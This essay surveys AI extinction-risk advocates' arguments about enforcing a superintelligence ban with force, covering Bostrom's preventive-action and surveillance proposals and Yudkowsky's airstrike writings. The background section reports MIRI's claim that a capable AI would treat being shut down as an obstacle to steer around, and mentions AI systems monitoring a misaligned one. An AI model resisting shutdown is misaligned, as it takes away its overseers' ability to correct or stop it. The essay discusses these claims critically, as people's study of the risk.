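# What AI extinction-risk advocates say about military force and pre-emptive action

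## Background: why a ban on advanced AI raises the question of force

Superintelligence (ASI) means AI much more capable than humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though several companies say they are trying. Extinction-risk advocates are people and groups who argue publicly that advanced AI could kill everyone and that policy should prevent it. They mostly ask for ordinary political measures, such as laws, a treaty, and a halt to certain kinds of research. Some have also written that states should be ready to sabotage or bomb a data centre, a building that houses the computers used for AI, if that is the only way left to stop someone building superintelligence.

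A few names recur throughout the dispute:

- Nick Bostrom is a philosopher, for many years at Oxford, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the extinction argument to a wide audience.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).
- Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which hundreds of prominent people signed in 2023, ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.
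- PauseAI campaigns for an international pause through lobbying and lawful protest.
- Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban and has blocked the entrances of AI companies.
- ControlAI, which began in London, lobbies legislators to prohibit superintelligence.

### The extinction argument

The core argument predates today's chatbots. In a passage of *Superintelligence* reprinted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Bostrom wrote that human beings "consist of useful resources (such as conveniently located atoms)" and depend on many more resources to live. A powerful machine with another use for these resources could easily cause human extinction without any malice.

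MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* sets out the steps of the argument. It says AI progress has no reason to stop at the human level, and gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to outplaying every human in three days. To finish long and difficult tasks, a system has to keep steering towards a result when something gets in the way, as the chess program Stockfish does without any malice. Being shut down would be an obstacle to almost any result, and so would people who might build a rival system. MIRI's researchers think developers cannot choose what the system steers towards, and that this makes its persistence dangerous. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, but nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do in new circumstances. To show who would win a conflict, the essay compares superintelligence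 to, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists thinking ten thousand times faster than people, which comes to about two hundred years of work every week.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) finds their argument vivid but unproved. Alignment, the work of getting an AI's goals to match what its makers intend, may be easier than the book's comparison with evolution suggests, since engineers, unlike natural selection, can stop the process, test and correct. A misaligned system might also fail if other AI systems were watching it and laboratories had tightened their security. Finally, Kraus sees no clear reason to assume, as the book does, a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first one strong enough to kill everyone.

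That last disagreement affects the case for using force. If capabilities rise gradually, governments will probably see smaller accidents first and can respond with milder measures, but if capabilities jump suddenly, governments have to act before they have seen anything go badly wrong.

### How likely the advocates and others think it is

AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk vary widely. In a large 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which compares them with chatbots' answers. The wording of the question made little difference to the median, which was 5% for three of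 the four versions and 10% for the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

Four MIRI researchers, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%. That is a little high as a summary of the survey they cite, since the median was half that. But they report that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task.

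Some people inside the AI companies now give similar figures. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". In September 2026 a senior researcher at Anthropic also put it above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hendrycks at more than 80% and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, at less than 0.01%. MIRI's research leadership says "upward of 90%" without an aggressive near-term policy response. Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, a figure that Kraus thinks is premature.

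These numbers are estimates, not measurements, and they don't all cover the same outcome. Some are about literal extinction, some include a permanent loss of control, and MIRI's is conditional on governments doing little. They also change over time. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, put the risk above 50% in April 2024 and between 10% and 20% in August 2026. He added that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

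The spread in risk estimates may matter less than it seems to when deciding whether to have a ban. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% risk is unacceptable, noting that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. But the difference between 5% and 99% matters a great deal when deciding what to risk in enforcing a ban.

### Why a ban would have to hold everywhere

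Most bans are useful even if some countries don't follow them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons. The treaty is still useful because one more nuclear power makes the world more dangerous without ending it.

If MIRI is right, anyone who built superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people of their own country, whether the builder was a company or an army, in a democracy or a dictatorship. MIRI calls the technology "a sort of global suicide bomb". Every government would therefore have a stake in what happens in every other country's data centres, and a ban covering only the United States and a few allies would achieve little.

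Competition makes restraint by one country harder still. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, they think the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are guesses about how long it would take to reach the frontier as it stood in 2025, and Scher and colleagues do not claim to know how far beyond it superintelligence lies.

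So anyone who proposes a ban on these grounds has to say what happens to a country that refuses. Scher and colleagues would start with inducements, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and then turn to economic sanctions. They expect that a coalition led by the United States and China would bring in nearly every other state. For any state that still refuses, their draft treaty provides for "Protective Actions", last-resort measures up to and including military strikes.

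Enforcing a worldwide ban by force makes sense only if some government could build superintelligence and would not be deterred by sanctions. It also requires some confidence that a strike would stop the project without starting a war as bad as the outcome it is meant to prevent. A person can accept the whole extinction argument and doubt that either condition holds. Someone who thinks the danger is real but survivable, or who expects defenders to contain the first dangerous system, can accept a ban that is sometimes broken.

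### Why AI training is a physical target

Training the most capable models takes a great deal of hardware in one or a few places, so a military strike would have a physical target even though software is easy to copy and hide.

The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer; total FLOP measures how much computing went into training a model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the figure that Scher and colleagues use. An H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps half of that in practice. For a thousand of them the arithmetic is:

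$$\frac{4 \times 10^{24}}{1000 \times 5 \times 10^{14}} = 8 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 93\ \text{days}$$

A thousand H100s would therefore take about three months. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips would cost $30 million, not including the building, and the leading companies train larger models on far more chips. Each H100 draws about 700 watts, so a hundred thousand of them draw 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. That is about as much as 60,000 American homes use on average.

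The chips are also hard to make, so a government cannot easily start an AI project from nothing. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines it uses to print the finest circuits.

Scher and colleagues use these facts mainly for verification. They think a ban is practical because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and the supply chain has few enough firms that new chips can be tracked. They would have intelligence agencies look for signs such as records of power consumption. Anything that helps inspectors find a site also helps an armed force target it, which is why proposals for a ban and proposals for strikes often concern the same buildings.

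The hardware needed for dangerous AI may not stay this conspicuous. Better algorithms and data let developers build a more capable model each year with the same amount of computing, so a dangerous project needs less hardware over time. Scher and colleagues add that the longer governments wait, the more chips will spread and the more the bottlenecks in the supply chain will loosen. For people who accept the extinction argument, this is a reason to act early.

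### Terms from nuclear strategy

Both the advocates and their critics take much of their vocabulary from the Cold War.

Deterrence means preventing an act by making a believable threat of harm that outweighs the expected gain. The United States promised to defend West Berlin, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and the Soviet army never attacked the city. As in most cases of successful deterrence, it is hard to prove that the threat was the reason. In the simplest model, a state would gain *B* from an act, would suffer harm *C* if punished, and believes the probability of punishment is *p*. The threat works when *p* × *C* is greater than *B*. Even a threat of terrible harm may fail if nobody believes it, because *p* is then very small.

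A government that fully accepted the extinction argument would have little reason to build superintelligence, and so would hardly need deterring. The threat of force is meant for governments that expect to gain from superintelligence, or that think someone else will build it anyway and would rather be first.

Under Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after being struck first. The United States and the Soviet Union were in this condition by about the end of the 1960s, when both had missiles in submarines and hardened silos that no surprise attack could reliably eliminate. Hendrycks and two co-authors named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after MAD. MAIM is a proposed condition in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance.

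Non-proliferation means keeping a dangerous technology from spreading to more states or groups. The main example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to let inspectors check their nuclear material.

Pre-emptive action is force used against an attack or danger that a state believes to be imminent. In June 1967, while Egyptian troops were massing near its border, Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground and defended the attack as pre-emptive. Historians still argue about whether Egypt was about to strike. Preventive action is force used against a danger expected later. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, an unfinished reactor near Baghdad, to keep Iraq from making nuclear weapons years later.

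Writers on AI do not always distinguish pre-emptive from preventive action, and the distinction is hard to draw in this case. Armies at a border are visible, but MIRI stresses that the point of no return in AI development is hard to predict. If that is right, a government that waits until the danger is plainly imminent may wait too long. A government that acts earlier is acting preventively, which other states and most lawyers judge more harshly than pre-emption.

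### The pause letter of March 2023

These questions reached the general public in the spring of 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human existence, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that laboratories should use it to develop shared safety rules with independent experts. The Decoder named Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus among those who signed. The letter eventually received more than 31,000 signatures.

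This request was modest compared with later ones. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not seeking a ban on all AI research or on products already for sale. The leading laboratories still did not pause. Six months later, in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute credited its letter with starting, or having "kicked off", "the global conversation about AI risk". That is the institute's assessment of its own work, though the letter did turn a specialists' argument into front-page news.

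The letter has one sentence on enforcement, which says that governments should step in and impose a moratorium if the laboratories do not stop quickly. It does not address what should happen if a government declines. Yudkowsky, who did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, addressed that case in *TIME* magazine a week after the letter was published, writing that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

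## Nick Bostrom on pre-emptive action and preventive policing

Bostrom (2002) made the case for using force against a dangerous technology two decades before Yudkowsky's 2023 article. *Existential Risks* defines an existential risk as a threat that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom doubted that treaties would be enough against such threats. A few unscrupulous countries could go ahead with a technology that all the others had outlawed, and bargaining over what they would get for cooperating could fail even if an agreement would benefit everyone. He therefore argued that states should keep a "last-resort readiness for preemptive action".

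### The nanotechnology case

His example is about nanotechnology, the building of machines at the scale of atoms. Suppose a leading laboratory has just made an assembler, a device that can build a wide range of objects to atomic precision. Most of the research behind it is public, so other laboratories will soon have their own. Someone could use an assembler to make tiny robots that copy themselves and eat up the biosphere, and a reliable defence is much harder to build than the robots. Bostrom concludes that sooner or later a hostile state, a hate group or a lone psychopath would release them. The only remedy he sees is to stop the technology from spreading until defences are ready. He hopes that most countries would accept limits on assemblers and thorough monitoring. For a country that refused, he would allow force under these conditions:

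- Failure to act would, with high probability, lead to existential catastrophe.
- Other states have tried persuasion and pressure, and these have failed.
- The intervention is strong enough to reduce the threat to an acceptable level, and no stronger.

He adds that the attackers might owe compensation to the country's people, many of whom would bear little or no blame for what their leaders did.

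In this extreme case, Bostrom thinks the need to prevent human extinction overrides the usual prohibition on violating sovereignty, and he calls acting "a responsibility that must not be abrogated". Even if the country had attacked no one, its decision to develop the technology without adequate regulation would count as aggression, because he thinks it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He calls such a strike pre-emptive, though it would usually count as preventive. He also wanted the public to debate the case early, because democracies find it hard to act before they have seen a danger demonstrated, and the first demonstration of this one might cause human extinction.

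Bostrom does endorse force here, but in a hypothetical case that removes most of the difficulties, since the danger is known and close to certain. He does not say who would establish that in practice, or what to do if the country had nuclear weapons and could retaliate. Elsewhere in the paper he treats all-out nuclear war as an existential risk, so a strike that started one could fail by his own standard.

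The passage is not about AI either. Bostrom listed "badly programmed superintelligence" among the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, and ranked it fourth by likelihood, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone shuts down. But he wanted superintelligence to arrive early, because he thought people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and it could help with the other risks. His argument for force applies to AI only if an unregulated AI project would very probably kill everyone, which he did not assert in 2002.

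### The nuclear monopoly and the Baruch Plan

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any AI project on their territory that seemed close to success. He thought a powerful state might try to acquire a foreign project by espionage, bribery or conquest, and if that failed, might destroy it, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. He presented this as a forecast and did not recommend it. He also thought AI projects would be hard to find, because the research needed only a personal computer. A personal computer is no longer enough to develop the most capable models.

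Bostrom drew a historical comparison with 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It could in theory have used this monopoly to create a singleton, his word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. One way was to threaten a nuclear first strike on the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme, and to carry out the threat if necessary. A gentler way was to offer to give up the monopoly in exchange for a strong international authority.

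The United States proposed a version of the gentler way in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The United States would have given up its bombs, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that no great power could block its own punishment. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, so he rejected the plan, and the arms race followed.

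Bostrom says that threatening a nuclear first strike now seems "borderline silly or morally obscene", and that an attempt at world conquest would have done almost unthinkable harm even during the US nuclear monopoly. But if a country with a vast technological lead could bring about a fair and representative world government by persuasion alone, he is not sure that anyone would have a cogent moral objection.

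### What Russell and von Neumann said

Bostrom names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann as prominent intellectuals who advocated "launching or threatening" a first strike. Russell mostly called for threatening one.

The philosopher Perkins (1994) reviewed Russell's statements from those years in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*. In September 1945 Russell wrote in a letter that he "should not dream of advocating" an American war on Russia. From then until 1947 he argued in public that the West should threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy, and he usually added that he expected the Soviets to give way. He grew more pessimistic in 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia. In March he offered no opinion on whether the threat would work. In May he wrote to Walter Marseille that he still favoured the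 threat, and added, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

Perkins thinks it matters morally whether a person who proposes an ultimatum expects the other side to accept it, and by that standard he finds only the Marseille letter close to indefensible. This distinction is a fair way to judge Russell's character, but it does less to defend the policy, since an ultimatum commits the country that issues it to war if the other side refuses. Russell acknowledged this in a 1959 BBC interview, saying that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

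Russell's later accounts conflict. After a talk at Westminster School in London in November 1948, he said that unless Russian policy changed, the choices were war before Russia had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission, and that the earlier war was clearly better than the later one. Newspapers reported that he had called for immediate war, which he denied. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille published the letter the following year. In the 1959 interview Russell said it was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war, and that he did not repent of it. He explained in his autobiography that he had forgotten. Perkins finds that hard to believe, because Russell had admitted in print in 1951 that he once hoped threats would move the Russians. But Perkins suspects that Russell really had forgotten the letter, and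 afterwards described it as milder than it was.

The evidence on von Neumann is weaker. In the well-known quotation, he asks why, if people proposed to bomb the Russians tomorrow, they should not do it today, and if today at five o'clock, why not at one. It comes from a profile that *Life* magazine published in February 1957, the month he died, so he never confirmed or disowned it there. If the report is accurate, he wanted to attack without an ultimatum. Bostrom says von Neumann may have been showing off his anti-communism to American officials, and thinks nobody can know whether he would have given the order. Bostrom also repeats, at second hand, a remark in which von Neumann called it "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it.

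No such war has happened. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the rivals coexisted, a possibility that Perkins says Russell underestimated in the Marseille letter. If the United States had acted on the belief that war was inevitable, it would have killed a great many people to prevent something that did not occur. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom cites an estimate, based on a record of near misses, that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war, but he also cites scholars who think the danger was always very low. We can't tell which of them is right from the one outcome we have observed.

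### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The 2019 paper is about technology in general. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and he thinks nobody has drawn a black one yet more because of luck than because of careful policy.

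He illustrates this by imagining that a nuclear weapon could be made from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. The physicists who discovered the easier method could not have kept it secret for long, since others would have found it independently. A government could not have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from circulation. Even if only a tiny fraction of people wanted to destroy a city, there would have been hundreds of them, and hundreds of cities would have been at risk.

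The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
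- The world has no reliable way to solve problems of coordination between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. That is far worse than both world wars but well short of extinction.

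| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people cause it | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, gain from doing something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to reply |
| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing slight harm, and the harm adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
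| 0 | Well-meaning people use a technology with a danger they have missed | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

A race to build superintelligence comes under Type 2a. In a footnote, Bostrom describes a leading developer who must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. If all developers believed their systems were safe, and would have gone ahead even without a race, the case would be closer to Type 0.

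### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world stable. He thinks the first, stopping technological development altogether, is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing particularly dangerous lines of work. The second, changing people's motives, would do little about Type 1. He estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would reduce that risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person or many thousands, so he spreads the probability roughly evenly over several powers of ten. Halving the number covers only 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 10% of a range of three powers and 5% of a range of six.

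That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing would stop any individual or small group from carrying out a gravely illegal act, with extremely high reliability. To show what this might take, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send a continuous feed to AI software, which alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world output. In a note, he says he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the other ways such a system could be used.

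Domestic surveillance does little to stop a race between states, and Bostrom thinks it could just as easily make one worse. His remedy for such races is global governance. An international body would ban the destructive use of the technology and inspect every country. In the nuclear case, it might also keep some weapons in case a state broke the ban. As far as the hypothesis is concerned, he writes, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if a single dominant superpower imposed the solution on everyone else. The 2019 paper comes no closer than this to the pre-emptive strike in the 2002 paper, and Bostrom presents it as something the argument permits, without saying that he wants it.

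Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that its possible truth is one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of reasons. He suggests starting with modest measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and better tracking of key materials. Still, the paper is less neutral than the disclaimer suggests, because he develops the case for stronger policing and global governance at length and, by his own account, says almost nothing about their possible downsides, which he considers well known.

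### Tyranny and error

The main objection is that a government able to prevent every forbidden act could also prevent every act of opposition. Bostrom grants that such powers could protect a despot from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority control every part of life. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, no rival state would be left to show a better way. He quotes Julian Sanchez, a writer on surveillance, who warned that even a system used scrupulously for years would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands.

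Bostrom replies that designers could require several independent parties to consent before the system operated, and could limit what each official saw. He adds that a system built carefully in calm times might keep a frightened government from building a worse one in a crisis. He also argues that waiting may not be possible, because such a system takes years to build and a new danger might leave only days to respond. Even if the risk of totalitarianism did rise overall, he thinks it might be worth accepting.

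The first reply depends on safeguards that nobody has shown to work at this scale, and Bostrom concedes that how likely they are to work in practice needs more study. The last reply fits poorly with his earlier work. In 2002 he counted a stable, repressive world government as an existential catastrophe, because humanity might never recover from it. Humanity could recover from many disasters that meet his 2019 definition of devastation, so protection against them might not justify even a small added chance of permanent tyranny, though protection against extinction might.

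The economist Robin Hanson, replying to an early version of Bostrom's argument, was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, also warned about the downsides of relying too much on governance.

Honest mistakes are a problem even with no tyrant in charge. Bostrom mentions that a frightened state might lock up anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. Of the people just over that line, about ninety-nine in every hundred would be innocent. He also describes the "unilateralist's curse": when many people can each take some drastic step alone, the chance that at least one of them misjudges and takes it rises with their number. His example is scientists deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery, but the same arithmetic applies to states deciding whether to strike. If nine states could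 each act alone, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it must, the chance of at least one mistaken strike would be

$$1 - 0.95^{9} \approx 37\%$$

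## Eliezer Yudkowsky on airstrikes and nuclear risk

In an article published in *TIME* on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky applied to AI the kind of argument that Bostrom had made about nanotechnology. Bostrom had attached conditions to a hypothetical case, whereas Yudkowsky was writing about existing companies, and the magazine gave him one day to write the article. He spent most of it arguing that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than people under present conditions, everyone on Earth will die, and he mentioned force in two sentences near the end.

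### What the article proposes

He wanted a worldwide and indefinite moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. If the United States went first, China would have to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage. He then listed what governments should do, in this order:

1. Shut down all the large clusters of GPUs, the type of chip (the H100 is one) that companies use to train their most powerful models.
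2. Shut down all the large training runs.
3. Put a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower it over the years as training methods become more efficient.
4. Make immediate agreements between countries, so that the banned work does not move abroad.
5. Track every GPU sold.
6. If intelligence says that a country outside the agreement is building a cluster, fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

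Yudkowsky might have exempted AI systems trained only to solve biology problems, but would have dropped the exemption if it complicated matters at all.

The threat of force would have to last a long time. Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years or more, and the ceiling on computing power would be falling throughout. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a limit of 100,000 chips would have to fall to about 100 after ten years. Many more sites would then violate the limit, and they would be much easier to hide than today's data centres.

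Yudkowsky left many details of the strike open. He did not name the attackers, but he went on to mention "allied nuclear countries", so he presumably meant the nuclear-armed members of the agreement. The target would be a large cluster, apparently still under construction, in a country that had not joined. He did not specify the weapons beyond the word "airstrike". An intelligence report would trigger the strike, but he set no standard of evidence for it and no minimum size for the cluster. He mentioned no warning, negotiation or sanctions beforehand, though it would be odd to take this as ruling them out, and in his later writing he puts diplomacy first.

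Yudkowsky later described a strike on a half-built data centre as pre-emptive. By the usual distinction it would be preventive, since the data centre could not yet train anything. He favours acting this early because, he says, nobody can calculate in advance where the dangerous thresholds are, and he could imagine a laboratory crossing one without noticing.

### The sentence about nuclear war

Yudkowsky wanted governments to make it explicit in their diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He also wanted them to say that the nuclear-armed allies would accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

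Some readers took this to mean that the allies should be ready to use nuclear weapons against a data centre or a country that refused to sign. It can also mean that the allies should bomb the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner might respond with nuclear ones. The wording favours the second reading, because a government that planned to fire its own nuclear missiles would hardly call that running "some risk" of an exchange. The only attack Yudkowsky had mentioned was also an airstrike. But the first reading is not absurd, because if preventing extinction ranks above preventing a full nuclear war, a government that could stop a project only with a nuclear weapon would seem to have permission to use one, and Yudkowsky had not yet said otherwise.

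The second half of the sentence also requires the reader to accept much more than the first. The ranking compares two outcomes, and most people would agree that the death of everyone is worse than a war that leaves survivors. Being willing to run a risk means accepting a higher chance of nuclear war in return for a lower chance that a training run goes ahead, and that run might not produce superintelligence at all. To accept this trade, a person has to agree with Yudkowsky about how likely the catastrophe is, as well as how bad it would be.

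### The clarification

Two days after the article came out, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that he had not suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to sign. He meant that if such a country is building a data centre that might kill everyone on Earth, the allies should be willing to destroy the data centre with conventional weapons, even if the country has nuclear weapons and threatens to use them in reply. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He said the "risk of nuclear exchange" was the risk that the other country would start one.

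This narrows the target, since a country could refuse to sign and be left alone as long as it did not build. It also makes clear who would use nuclear weapons first. But that does not make the policy safer, because people in the cities on either side would be in much the same danger whoever fired first. He also went further than in the article, where he had written of "some risk", by considering a case in which Russia is building a large data centre and would certainly answer its destruction with nuclear weapons. He wrote that allies who believed the project might kill everyone would still not think it in their interest to let Russia go ahead.

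Critics had pointed out that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them. Yudkowsky agreed and called it extraordinary for an alliance to announce that it would strike a non-member. He thought the plan needed this policy because a ban that every country had to join voluntarily would be impossible. With the policy, he thought, the allies might survive even if Russia stayed out.

Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. He thinks that without the attack, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. The raid is a precedent for only part of the proposal, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1981 and Israel did not have to consider nuclear retaliation.

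### Why he spelled out the threat

Yudkowsky wrote so openly about force partly for moral reasons. In a note of 30 March he credited George Orwell and Robert Heinlein with teaching him to acknowledge that politics rests on force. Passing a law means people who defy it go to jail, and guards may shoot them if they try to escape. An effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He thinks anyone who asks for such a treaty should state these consequences, so that opponents can argue that they are too severe.

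MIRI also presents plain speaking as its strength. In *Book Review* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that when he was making grants for AI safety work, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of its newer rivals, and it answered "moral clarity".

Yudkowsky added that threatening such things without ever having to do them is "not very morally distinct" from doing them, though he granted that the number of people who actually die matters too. This standard is stricter than the one Perkins applied to Bertrand Russell, since Perkins gave credit to a person who proposes an ultimatum and sincerely expects the other side to yield. By his own standard, Yudkowsky cannot defend the airstrike policy mainly by saying nobody would ever need to carry it out.

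His other reason was strategic. In his Russian example, Britain, the United States and China come to believe that large training runs could kill everyone, and Russia starts to build a data centre for one. Russia has credibly promised to answer any conventional attack with nuclear weapons, and it expects the allies to back down, but they are so frightened that they will attack anyway. Neither side wants a nuclear war, but they get one because Russia has misjudged the allies. If the allies had made their intentions clear well in advance, Russia could have decided not to build.

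In the simple model of deterrence, whether Russia builds the data centre depends on how likely it thinks a strike is, even if the allies' intentions stay the same. Suppose the data centre is worth 30 units to Russia and a strike would do Russia 100 units of harm. If vague diplomatic language leads Russia to put the chance of a strike at 20%, the expected harm is 20 and Russia builds. If a plain warning raises its estimate to 90%, the expected harm is 90 and Russia does not build.

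Yudkowsky points out that this would hold even if the allies were wrong about AI, because Russia would still need to know that they believe in the danger and will act on it. He is right that a government resolved to strike should say so, but this gives it no reason to resolve to strike. A warning also works only if the other country believes it and can still change course. If Russia has publicly promised to retaliate and the allies have publicly promised to attack, each may expect the other to give way, and their promises make it harder for either to back down.

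In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that both World Wars started because it was unclear what would lead countries to use force, which is far too simple. He was more careful in 2026, when he described one historical view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he read the British warnings himself, without professional diplomats to explain them, and mistook their polite wording for a wish to conciliate. Yudkowsky also mentioned Saddam Hussein, who is thought to have misunderstood American diplomacy in a similar way before he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

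Kuwait supports Yudkowsky's argument best. Eight days before Iraq invaded, the American ambassador, April Glaspie, told Saddam Hussein that Washington took no position on his border dispute with Kuwait, although historians disagree about how much this influenced him. Poland is a weaker example. Britain publicly guaranteed Polish independence in March 1939 and signed a treaty of mutual assistance with Poland a week before Germany invaded. Hitler knew about these promises but doubted that a government which had given way over Czechoslovakia would go to war for Poland, so plainer wording would probably not have changed his mind.

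### The book and the North Korean example

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to enforcement in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They propose gathering the computing power that could train or run more powerful AI into places that observers from several countries can monitor. They suggest, as a cautious limit, that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced 2024 chips without such monitoring. Police would deal with an individual who kept nine in a garage, so most enforcement would not involve airstrikes.

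To illustrate defiance by a state, they imagine that the United States, Britain, China and Russia take the danger seriously, but another nuclear power thinks it is nonsense and starts to build a data centre to advance AI. They say the allies should tell the other country that the project frightens them and ask it to stop. If it refuses, the allies should warn that they will destroy the data centre by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrike, and should carry out the attack even under threat of nuclear retaliation. The 2023 list did not include cyberattack or sabotage. Russia, the holdout in Yudkowsky's earlier example, is now one of the allies.

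Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026) mainly to argue against private violence, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The essay also has his fullest account of how states should use force. His example of a holdout is North Korea, which he says has around 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he argues, diplomats should tell its government that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that they will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons, "out of terror for our lives and the lives of our children", unless it shuts the site down. If diplomacy fails, he thinks they should carry out the strike.

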